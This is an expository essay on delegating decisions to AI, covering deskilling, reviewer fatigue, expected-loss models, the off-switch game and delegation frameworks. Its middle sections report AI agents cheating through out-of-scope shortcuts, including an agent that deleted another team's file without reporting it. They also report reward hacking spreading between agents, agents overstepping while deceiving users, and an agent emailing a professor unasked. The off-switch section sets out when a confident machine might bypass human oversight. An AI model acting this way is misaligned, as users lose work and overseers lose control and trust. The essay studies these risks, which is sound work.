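A person who is supposed to take over from a machine needs to be able to do the task. The best-known evidence of deskilling among doctors comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at procedures that experienced doctors there carried out without AI, before and after the centres began to use it routinely. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the change and in 22.4% in the three months after.

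If the AI caused that drop, the doctors had quickly come to depend on the marks on the screen. But the study compared two periods without assigning anyone to use or avoid AI, so the patients or something else may have differed between them. It covered 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors and can't show whether the decline would last or a few weeks of practice would reverse it. The result is worrying enough to justify a trial.

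Even a real loss of skill may not matter if nobody needs the skill any more. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, said he used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

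His example is encouraging, but those surgeons were still operating, with better tools, and could see what their instruments were doing. Someone who oversees an AI system needs the old skill to judge whether the system's answer is any good, even if the system is always available. Systems also sometimes go down, and Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, said at the same event that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

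### Overseeing AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make all of these problems worse, and that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent produces plans, messages and file changes faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for approval. The user has to work as a colleague, safety inspector and subject expert at once, and soon starts to approve requests without reading them closely. The user also gets less practice at the task itself and becomes worse at judging later requests.

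Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired users' approvals could affect the agents' training. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and may use it in training. A tired user might approve a thin plan because it reads smoothly, while a rested user might reject it. If developers count a tired user's approval the same as a rested user's, training will favour short, confident summaries that are easy to approve, and these make bad plans even harder to spot. This could happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and haven't measured it, but each step is plausible.

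They propose remedies for both the companies that build agents and those that use them. The right-hand column adds some likely costs.

| Problem | Remedy | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent speaks first and the person follows | The person records a view before seeing the agent's | Slower work |
| Approvals become automatic | Managers plant known errors and see who catches them | Staff feel watched |
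| There are too many requests | The agent finishes a whole piece of work, then shows every change together | Errors come to light later |
| Skills fade | Staff regularly do the task without AI | Worse results on those occasions |
| The approver benefits from saying yes | A different person reviews the work | More staff time |

Recording a view before hearing the agent's would address a problem Anthropic's experts had, because in about three quarters of the choices the agent stated its side before the expert had taken one. It wouldn't have helped the experts who had already taken a side and gave it up, although a written record would have shown that they changed their minds.

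Managers can plant errors in an agent's work to measure how well a reviewer catches mistakes. If a manager hides 20 mistakes in a month of work and the reviewer catches eight, the manager knows the review is weak, even if the reviewer feels diligent. The test also doesn't rely on reviewers noticing when they are tired. But a reviewer who learns what the planted errors look like may get better at finding them without getting better at finding real ones.

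Mitchell and colleagues draw their list of remedies from research on older automation and on how people use software, and they don't test the remedies together on AI agents. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI, and that tracking how long people spend on each approval is a form of workplace surveillance.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions while a longer plan is already under way. This seems right for someone who has to approve every step. It is a less convincing argument for more approvals, since people could also adapt by requiring fewer and saving their attention for the steps they can't undo. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar,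 which is to set limits within which the agent may act alone.

Practising without AI is probably the hardest remedy to introduce, because the risk falls on patients rather than on the doctors who need the practice. In the colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 14 more patients out of every 100 when they had the software. If a hospital switches the software off one day in ten to keep its doctors in practice, the patients booked for that day get a less thorough examination.

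## How can one work out whether to hand over a given decision?

Anyone considering handing over a decision can start by estimating how often each way of making it would go wrong and how much harm the mistakes would do. For example, a hospital considering switching off its polyp-detection software one day in ten, to keep its doctors in practice, needs to know how many polyps doctors miss with and without the software, how much a missed polyp harms a patient, and how often the software is unavailable.

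### Adding up the losses

A simple rule compares three arrangements: the machine decides alone, the person decides alone, or the machine decides and the person reviews its choice before it takes effect. Let L be the loss from a wrong decision, p(m) the machine's error rate and p(h) the person's. Deciding takes the person t in time and effort, reviewing takes c, and a reviewer catches a share r of the machine's errors.

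In this example, a machine is wrong 5% of the time, a person is wrong 15% of the time, and a reviewer catches 60% of the machine's errors. The table applies the rule to two decisions, with amounts in euros. For a choice of route, a mistake costs 5, deciding costs 0.50 and reviewing costs 0.30. For a command to a chemical plant, a mistake costs 1,000,000, and deciding and reviewing cost 500 each.

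| Arrangement | Expected loss | Route | Plant command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | p(m)L | 0.25 | 50,000 |
| Person alone | p(h)L + t | 1.25 | 150,500 |
| Machine, then review | p(m)(1 − r)L + c | 0.40 | 20,500 |

The machine should choose the route alone, and a person should review the plant command. The error rates are the same in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from the stakes and the cost of people's time. Review is worthwhile when the errors it prevents would cost more than the reviewing, which is when p(m) × r × L is greater than c. Here the reviewer saves 3% of L on average, so a 30-cent route review is worthwhile once a wrong route would cost more than 10 euros. A missed flight could cost more than that, so a driver with a plane to catch should probably check the route.

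In this example, higher stakes strengthen the case for review but not for having the person decide alone. That would be best for the plant only if the person's error rate were below 2%, the rate that the machine and reviewer achieve together.

### Reviewers who overturn correct choices

The least certain number in the rule is r, because people who watch a reliable machine tend to stop checking it. But at the plant, a reviewer who catches only 10% of the errors still reduces the expected loss from 50,000 to 45,500 euros, including the 500 euros for the review. The review is worth its cost as long as the reviewer catches more than 1% of the errors.

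That result depends on the reviewer never making matters worse. Suppose the reviewer also overturns a share f of the machine's correct choices, and each of these mistakes also costs a million. The expected loss is then [p(m)(1 − r) + (1 − p(m))f]L + c. The table shows this loss for the plant, where the expected loss with the machine alone is 50,000.

| Share of errors caught | No correct choices overturned | 2% overturned | 5% overturned |
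|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20,500 | 39,500 | 68,000 |
| 30% | 35,500 | 54,500 | 83,000 |
| 10% | 45,500 | 64,500 | 93,000 |

Even a small f, the share of correct choices the reviewer overturns, does a lot of damage when the machine is wrong only 5% of the time, because there are 19 correct choices for every wrong one. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors makes the results worse overall by overturning more than about 3% of the correct choices. If the machine's error rate falls to 1%, that limit drops to about 0.6%. This fits what Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI performed better than the human.

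Review can also hide the machine's own error rate, which people need for the calculation. At the plant, the machine gets 95% of commands right, and a good review raises that to 98%. A manager who sees only the final results will think the machine's error rate is 2% and its expected loss without review is 20,000. Since the plant now loses 20,500 with review, dropping it looks like a small saving. If the manager does so, the expected loss rises to 50,000.

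Human corrections can hide how often a machine is wrong, a problem Azevedo (2026) calls masking in *Minimal Oversight*. In his example, a machine is right 67% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so the finished work is right 90% of the time and the machine seems about 35% more competent than it is. He recommends keeping separate records of the machine's output and the corrected work, and basing the machine's authority only on the first.

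Azevedo also calculates how much of a machine's work a reviewer must read. If the machine is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of the errors in whatever they read, and the work has to be 80% right, the reviewer must read at least 85% of it. Reading all of it would raise accuracy to only 84%, so a team that needs 90% needs a better machine or a better reviewer.

### Formal and real authority

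Besides making accidental errors, a machine or any other delegate may pursue something different from what the person wants, as when an employee favours projects that will look good on a CV. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, where the principal is the person who delegates and the agent is whoever receives the task.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual influence over what is decided. In their model, a boss and a subordinate can each put effort into finding out which projects are good. A boss who has done the research picks the project she prefers. A boss who hasn't does best to approve the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests are close enough, because a project picked blindly could be terrible. The subordinate then has real authority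 without formal authority.

A boss who hands over formal authority as well can no longer stop a project she dislikes, but the subordinate works harder at finding good ones because nobody will overrule the result. This benefit mostly disappears with a machine, since a program doesn't search harder when its decisions are final. The rest of the model applies well to machines. A manager who receives 200 requests a day from AI agents and has time to examine 20 has formal authority over all 200 and real authority over about 20.

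### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

If a delegate knows more than the boss but wants something slightly different, the boss can ask for advice and then decide, or let the delegate decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared these options and found that delegating is better as long as their aims don't differ too much relative to the boss's uncertainty.

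In the standard numerical case, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a budget to spend on repairs. The boss thinks every number is equally likely to be right. The delegate knows the right number but prefers one that is higher by b. The boss's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the right one.

A boss who decides without any information should choose 0.5, and loses 1/12 on average, or about 0.083. If b is 0.1, a boss who delegates gets an action that is always 0.1 too high, and loses 0.1 squared, or 0.01.

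Asking the delegate for advice works less well than delegating. The boss knows that the delegate would like to exaggerate, so she would mark down any precise number, and the delegate would exaggerate more to make up for it. Only a vague message is credible. At best, the delegate says "low" when the right number is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the boss picks the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. The delegate has no reason to lie about the range, because when the right number is exactly 0.3, the delegate wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. The boss's average loss is 0.031, about three times the loss from delegating.

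The table repeats the calculation for other values of b. In the last column, the delegate may choose any number up to 1 − b.

| Bias b | Deciding uninformed | Taking advice | Delegating | Delegating with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

When the delegate's bias is above about 0.29, delegating without a limit is worse than deciding in ignorance. At a bias of 0.3, delegating with the limit is still better than deciding in ignorance. The limit matters little when the delegate nearly agrees with the boss, but it becomes very important as they disagree more.

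Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the boss worse off than delegating outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A delegate who expects a veto has a reason to distort proposals to get them approved, and the boss will sometimes veto a good one. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, argued that this result doesn't hold in a different, reasonable model. The economics therefore doesn't settle whether action by exception is better than letting the machine act alone.

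Asking an expert for advice looks better than handing over the decision when the expert also chooses what to find out. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (2019), Deimen and Szalay point out that an expert who will make the decision learns only which action suits the expert, while an expert who has to persuade someone else may gather information useful to both, because the listener discounts advice based on anything else.

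Several of these assumptions don't fit machines well. Dessein's delegate knows exactly which action is right, whereas a machine also makes ordinary mistakes, which add to the loss from its bias. His delegate distorts its advice because it anticipates how the boss will react, which a route planner does not do. If a program's reports are always 0.1 too high and the boss knows this, she can subtract 0.1 and lose nothing, so she does better to take the program's advice than to delegate the decision to it. A language model may be harder to correct, since it can produce a persuasive case for whatever it recommends.

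The boss in the model also knows the bias, b. She might learn an employee's bias over years of working together, whereas she can run a machine through thousands of test cases before handing anything over. This is an advantage, but the tests are useful only if the machine's bias stays the same afterwards.

### How much do AI agents cheat?

One way to measure the gap between what a user wants and what an AI agent pursues is to count how often the agent cheats. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. Its use of the word does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive. This definition suits Dessein's model, where the gap, b, affects the boss in the same way whatever causes it.

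The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of test runs in which each of 20 AI models cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the full range of these rates and some of the method. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

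| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and three of Google's models have very different rates. Rates also differ between versions. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. A buyer therefore can't judge an agent by its maker or by an earlier version. A low cheating rate also doesn't mean that a model is safe in other ways. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker hides in the material an agent reads.

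Differences this large can change the result of the loss calculation. Suppose an undetected cheat costs a company 1,000 euros, and a review costs 30 euros and catches half of the cheats. Reviewing saves money if the agent cheats more than 6% of the time. On Gray Swan's figures, the company would let Claude Fable 5.2 work alone but would review Gemini 4 Neon. The uncertainty is wide, though. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which includes the 6% threshold, so the company couldn't tell whether to review it.

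The company also shouldn't assume that the rates in 25 scenarios will hold in its own work. It may catch fewer than half of the cheats, because a cheat is often an attempt to pass the checks a reviewer relies on. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that the evaluator METR maintains, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and 25 involved both overstepping and deception. Researchers have trouble counting cheats too. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that people and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, and tries to solve this by planting shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one.

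An agent's tendency to cheat also depends on what its teammates do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents shared a record of their work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. The share that cheated was 94% when the cheat they saw had been accepted, and still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

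The habit carried over to new work. When Vaid gave agents a fresh problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. A company that tests an agent alone may therefore greatly underestimate b for the same agent in a team. Its reviewers also need to remove rejected cheats from the shared record, not just mark them as rejected.

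### The off-switch game

Dessein's delegate knows the right decision but prefers a different one. A machine could instead want what its user wants but be unsure what that is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when such a machine would have a reason to let a person switch it off.

The machine can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. Suppose switching off is worth 0 to the person, while the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

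Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Waiting for a person who knows the true value is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person will stop the action if it is bad. A machine with the same goals as the person should therefore wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. Waiting helps because the person's choice gives the machine information about the action's value, which a random power cut would not.

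But people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e, or 6 − 14e. This falls to zero when e is about 43%, and above that the machine should switch itself off rather than ask.

A more confident machine has much less reason to wait. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, where e is the person's error rate, so bypassing the person is better once e exceeds about 9.5%. At a probability of 0.99, the limit is about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool by itself. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

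People make more mistakes when little depends on the choice, so assuming a fixed error rate is a little unfair to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this and suppose that the machine's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The machine's incentive to wait is then σ² × S − |μ| × C, where S measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the action's true value and C is the chance that the person overrides the machine's best guess. The incentive is higher when the machine is more uncertain or the person more discerning, and lower when the machine's estimate of the action's value is further from zero.

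If a designer makes the machine very uncertain about what its user wants, it will keep proposing the wrong things, and this gets worse the more actions it has to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between the machine's uncertainty and the person's irrationality. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified.

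The game leaves out some things that matter in practice. It assumes that waiting does no harm, which would be a poor assumption for a car about to hit something. It also makes the person's choice the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Finally, the game assumes that the machine's goal is what is best for the person, which the cheating figures put in doubt.

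The evidence that people review machines badly is a problem here, because in this game it gives a confident machine a reason to ignore them. An owner may still want a machine that always stops when told to, even when its own calculation favours carrying on. The machine's confidence may be wrong, and an off switch is of little use if it works only when the machine is already uncertain.

### Two schemes for sorting tasks

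Few managers will estimate p(m), r and b for each task. Two proposals from 2026 replace the numbers with features that people can judge more easily.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a task by eleven characteristics, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, whether people can undo it, and how far success is a matter of taste. The scheme applies when people delegate to AI agents and when agents delegate to each other or to people.

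For routine tasks that people can easily reverse, an agent with a good record gets standing permission. In areas such as healthcare, it gets permission only for the current task and only until that task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate. An agent that passes on part of its work can pass on only the permissions that part needs. If something fails and people can undo the damage, the system may automatically give the task to another agent. If the task is critical and irreversible, the system must stop or call a person.

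Tomašev and colleagues also propose splitting any task whose result is too hard to check into smaller tasks, until someone can check each one. This is sensible for software, where tests can cover each part, but it works less well when every part is fine and the whole is still a bad idea. They would exempt short, predictable, unimportant tasks from all of this, since checking credentials and drawing up terms could take more effort than the task is worth. For the same reason, the machine could choose the route without review.

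They want trusted agents to get more freedom and untrusted ones to face spending caps and compulsory oversight. But an agent can build a misleadingly good record by accepting only easy work, so they suggest separate credentials for separate skills.

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) offers something closer to a form that a team could fill in. The team rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can check the output, how bad an error would be, and how well the AI has done on this type of task before. A matrix then converts these ratings into a tier. In tier 1 the AI assists a person, in tier 2 a person reviews everything before delivery, in tier 3 people check a sample afterwards, and in tier 4 the AI works alone within set bounds, with occasional audits. "No AI" means a person does the task unaided.

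| Task and track record | Minor consequences | Medium | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well defined, easy to check, mature record | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Well defined, easy to check, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Well defined, fairly easy to check, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Fairly well defined and checkable, established record | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
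| Fairly well defined and checkable, emerging record | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| Poorly defined or hard to check | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| No record yet | Tier 1, as a pilot | Tier 1, as a pilot | No AI |

Bara recommends that an AI complete at least three clean work cycles before moving from tier 1 to tier 2, five more before tier 3 and eight more before tier 4. One critical error moves it down at once, and any team member can demote it without asking permission. A named person is responsible for every output at every tier. The AI starts each new task with no record, however capable it is in general. This is the right response to the differences Gray Swan found between models and versions.

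The matrix and the loss calculation both put the route at tier 4 and a plant command that people can easily check at tier 2. They disagree when nobody can easily check the command. The matrix assigns it to a person working without AI, even though the expected loss is 150,500 if the person errs 15% of the time, compared with 50,000 for the machine alone.

Bara could reply, often correctly, that nobody knows the machine's error rate is 5% if nobody can check its output. But none of the four ratings covers how well people do the task, so a team could follow the matrix exactly and still give a serious decision to someone who gets it wrong more often than the machine would. A fifth rating for human performance would help.

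Neither scheme has much evidence behind it. Bara illustrates his with an imaginary six-person software team and says his thresholds still need calibrating in real teams. *Intelligent AI Delegation* is a framework without numerical thresholds, so two companies could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

### What the sums leave out

The plant example shows how much evidence it takes to establish a low error rate. Dropping the review makes sense only if the machine's error rate is below about 0.08%, because the reviewer would then save less than 500 euros. To be 95% confident that the rate is this low, the plant would need to see about 3,600 commands in a row without an error. At ten commands a day, this would take a year. A company that makes one comparable decision a year would probably replace the machine several times before it had enough cases. Decisions with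 what Moor considered fuzzy standards have no error rate to measure.

An expected loss is also an average, and averages are a good guide when the same decision comes up many times and no single result is ruinous. A driver who loses 25 cents a trip on average will hardly notice the bad trips. But suppose a machine makes one decision a day, each with a 0.1% chance of destroying the company. The chance that the company is destroyed within a year is about 31%, and the money saved on good days can't bring it back. A company facing that risk could reasonably pay more for a review than the expected loss the review prevents.

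Losses from AI agents seem uneven in this way. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI classifier rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79% of them and irreversible or critical in 3.4%. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than a small annoyance. Even so, a single value of L would describe neither the typical case nor the worst.

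Choosing L also means choosing whose losses count. Suppose a bank compares two programs for deciding on loans. Out of every 100 applications, program A wrongly refuses two and wrongly approves three, while program B wrongly refuses four and wrongly approves one. Both are wrong 5% of the time. If a bad loan costs the bank 10,000 euros and a wrongful refusal costs it nothing, the bank loses an average of 300 euros per application with A and 100 with B, so it should choose B.

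But an applicant who is wrongly refused may lose a home or a business. If that loss is worth 20,000 euros and the bank counts it in full, the average loss per application is 700 euros with A and 900 euros with B, so the bank should choose A. The bank and its applicants could therefore disagree about which program to use even if they agreed on every error rate.

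## Which decisions do people choose to keep?

Many people care about who makes a decision as well as how it turns out, but the loss calculation counts only how it turns out. They will accept a somewhat worse result in order to decide for themselves, and economists have measured how much worse.

### Paying to decide

A person who refuses to delegate may expect to do better alone, so an experiment has to separate wanting control from expecting a better result. Owens, Grossman and Fackler did this with a quiz in *The Control Premium* (2014). Before taking it, each participant looked at each of her questions for 15 seconds and estimated her chance of answering it correctly. She did the same for her partner's questions, estimating the partner's chance. Then she chose repeatedly between a bet that paid $20 if she got a particular question right and one that paid $20 if her partner got a different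 question right. The screen showed her two estimates but not the questions, so she had only the estimates to compare.

Participants had good reason to estimate their chances honestly. For a randomly chosen question, the computer drew a random chance of winning. If it was higher than the participant's estimate, she played a lottery with that chance of winning $20. If it was lower, she won $20 for a correct answer. Someone who overstated her chances of answering correctly would miss lotteries with better odds, and someone who understated them would play lotteries with worse odds.

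Someone who gives herself a 60% chance and her partner 65%, but still bets on herself, gives up 5% of $20, or one dollar, in expected earnings. If participants had wanted only money, their own estimates would have led them to bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices. They did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of the expected earnings from the bets, or $0.62 to $1.19 according to the 2012 draft by Owens and colleagues.

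Participants varied widely around that average. Over 80% followed a consistent rule, betting on themselves whenever doing so cost less than some fixed amount. The most common amount was zero, though more than a quarter would pay for control and some would pay to avoid it.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, set up a game between bosses and subordinates. Whoever had the right to decide chose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success more likely. The boss stated the minimum effort she would require from the subordinate before handing over the decision. At that minimum, she should value keeping the decision and delegating it equally.

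Each option is a gamble with known chances and prizes, so Bartling and colleagues also had the bosses price the two gambles as ordinary lotteries, with no decision attached. If a boss prices the delegation lottery at 12 points and the control lottery at 10, control itself must have been worth 2 points to her. A large majority of participants put a positive value on control.

In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), participants gave up money to control their own payoff, and knew this was not the most profitable choice. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp found that most people value choosing for its own sake, but a substantial minority would rather not choose.

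People may be satisfied with a little control over a decision. In Estache (2025), participants solved tasks and chose whether their own answer or a partner's would determine their pay. They preferred their own, but that preference disappeared when the alternative was a lottery that gave each answer an equal chance of counting.

### Forgiving people but not programs

People are also reluctant to leave decisions to a program after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants watched an algorithm make forecasts, a human make them, both, or neither. They then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

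A forecaster's past errors matter only in comparison with the alternative's, and these participants had seen that the human forecasts were worse than the formula's. There is still some reason to prefer a person, who may learn from a mistake that a fixed formula would repeat.

The same three researchers looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). Participants could use their own forecasts or those of an algorithm that experts had built. Far more chose the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. This is useful for a company with a good algorithm and reluctant staff, since small adjustments can't make the forecasts much worse. But a company could also persuade people to accept an algorithm by giving them a control that has almost no effect.

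Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated the experiment and only partly confirmed the result. They also found that letting people choose the type of algorithm made them more willing to use it, but letting them choose what information went into it did not. A later pricing experiment supports the original finding. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), between 45% and 86% of participants delegated, and significantly more did so when they could override the algorithm.

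The evidence for a general aversion to algorithms has held up less well. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela pooled 440 results from 76,142 people in *Not all AI is created equal* (2025). On average, consumers responded less favourably to AI by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect. It was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years, especially when people judged the AI's competence.

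Jackson Lu of MIT and his colleagues pooled more than 160 studies to find out when people prefer AI to humans. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and don't think the decision needs tailoring to an individual. MIT Sloan gives the example of predicting a product's sales, which meets both conditions.

Some apparent distrust of algorithms may be the reluctance to delegate that Owens and colleagues measured. In *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), the same participants could delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI agent and to a human agent. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

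### Where people stop in 2026

Forecasting experiments offer people one decision at a time, while the survey by Wheeler and colleagues covered 45 everyday tasks. Respondents rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

| Area of life | Average | Want none of it automated | Want all of it automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
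| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Communication averaged 2.37, close to travel, while physical health, creative work and professional tasks all averaged just under 2. People were more divided about money than the average shows, with about as many wanting to hand over everything as wanting to hand over nothing.

Respondents wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, expected to save money or had already used AI for the task. They wanted less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. After accounting for these and other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found no clear link between how much automation respondents wanted and how much they thought the task affected their own long-term well-being or that of people they cared about. This is some evidence against the idea that people keep the most serious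 decisions and hand over the rest. However, the analysis also adjusted for the area of life, so it would miss any effect of seriousness that appears as a difference between areas, such as mental health and travel.

Software developers have more experience with agents than most people. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI in their work. The researchers sorted the 1,535 responses, each about a particular task, by the most autonomy the developer would allow. In 74% of them, the developer allowed at most action by consent, so nothing the AI produced could take effect without approval. Another 10% allowed action by exception, and 16% allowed full automation.

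| Kind of work | Typical limit | Odds of accepting more autonomy, compared with development |
|---|---|---|
| Development, such as coding and fixing bugs | AI acts with approval | 1 |
| Testing, code review and security | AI acts with approval | 1.67 |
| Infrastructure and operations | AI acts with approval | No clear difference |
| Design and planning | AI only suggests | 0.42 |
| Mentoring, communication, learning and documentation | AI only suggests | 0.33 |

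Developers kept some tasks entirely for themselves, especially mentoring. "It's a human thing that shouldn't be handed off to technology," one of them wrote. Others had concerns about design that were closer to weighing possible losses, since a misjudged design can derail a whole project.

Developers who saw a task as part of who they were, or simply enjoyed it, were less willing to let AI proceed without their approval. How valuable they considered the task did not predict how much autonomy they would allow. Those who felt accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. Developers were more willing to let AI make the decisions on demanding tasks. Those with more experience with AI also accepted more autonomy, but experience in software development was not associated with accepting more.

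The 74% is probably a little high, because about 8% of responses fell between two levels and Choudhuri and colleagues counted each at the lower one. The developers were also describing what they wanted, which may differ from what they would choose in practice.

### An email sent without asking

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed how people reacted to an agent after it had acted. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files and send messages, for five ordinary tasks. In one task, the agent emailed a professor without first showing the student the message.

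After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The email scored 4.65, and no other task scored above 2.85. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as a risk or source of confusion. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review in case there was something to add or leave out.

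Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that the user is sorry the agent went beyond what the user would have authorised, even if it did the work well. Eight students had a milder form of this reaction when the agent planned a two-day schedule and they were surprised to find that it had also saved a file without telling them.

The seriousness of the task again explains little. Checking which version of an assignment to hand in had the highest stakes, yet the wish for approval was only 2.40. In that task the agent only named a file, which the student could look at before submitting anything, whereas the email had already reached somebody else. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several ways, so they can't say whether the cause was that nobody could undo the email, that another person saw it, or both. Ordinary dissatisfaction may also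 have contributed, since students rated the email task the least successful of the five.

In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, communication was among the things people most wanted to automate. The two results are compatible if people are happy to let a machine write their messages but want to press "send" themselves.

Experienced users seem to relax this rule. Anthropic reported in 2026 that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approving each action in a larger share of sessions than beginners did, and also interrupted it more often. They moved from consent towards exception, which most of the Microsoft responses ruled out.

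The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A developer can let an agent change files freely for an hour and then read everything before it goes into the product. That counts as unapproved action in Anthropic's records but as approval in the Microsoft study. People who disliked giving up control may also have stopped using the agent before they became experienced users. Still, an agent whose defaults were based on surveys alone would probably ask for approval more often than experienced users want.

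### Handing over a moral decision

The gap between what people say and what they do is wider for moral decisions. In 2018 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. They objected partly because they thought machines could not fully think and feel, and they objected less if a human kept oversight.

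Those participants were judging someone else's arrangement, whereas *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) gave people a moral decision of their own. They could give $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, or switch to giving $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and others could delegate it to another participant. Those who delegated would never learn what the delegate chose.

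| Group | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly students, real donation | 17.0% | 6.8% |
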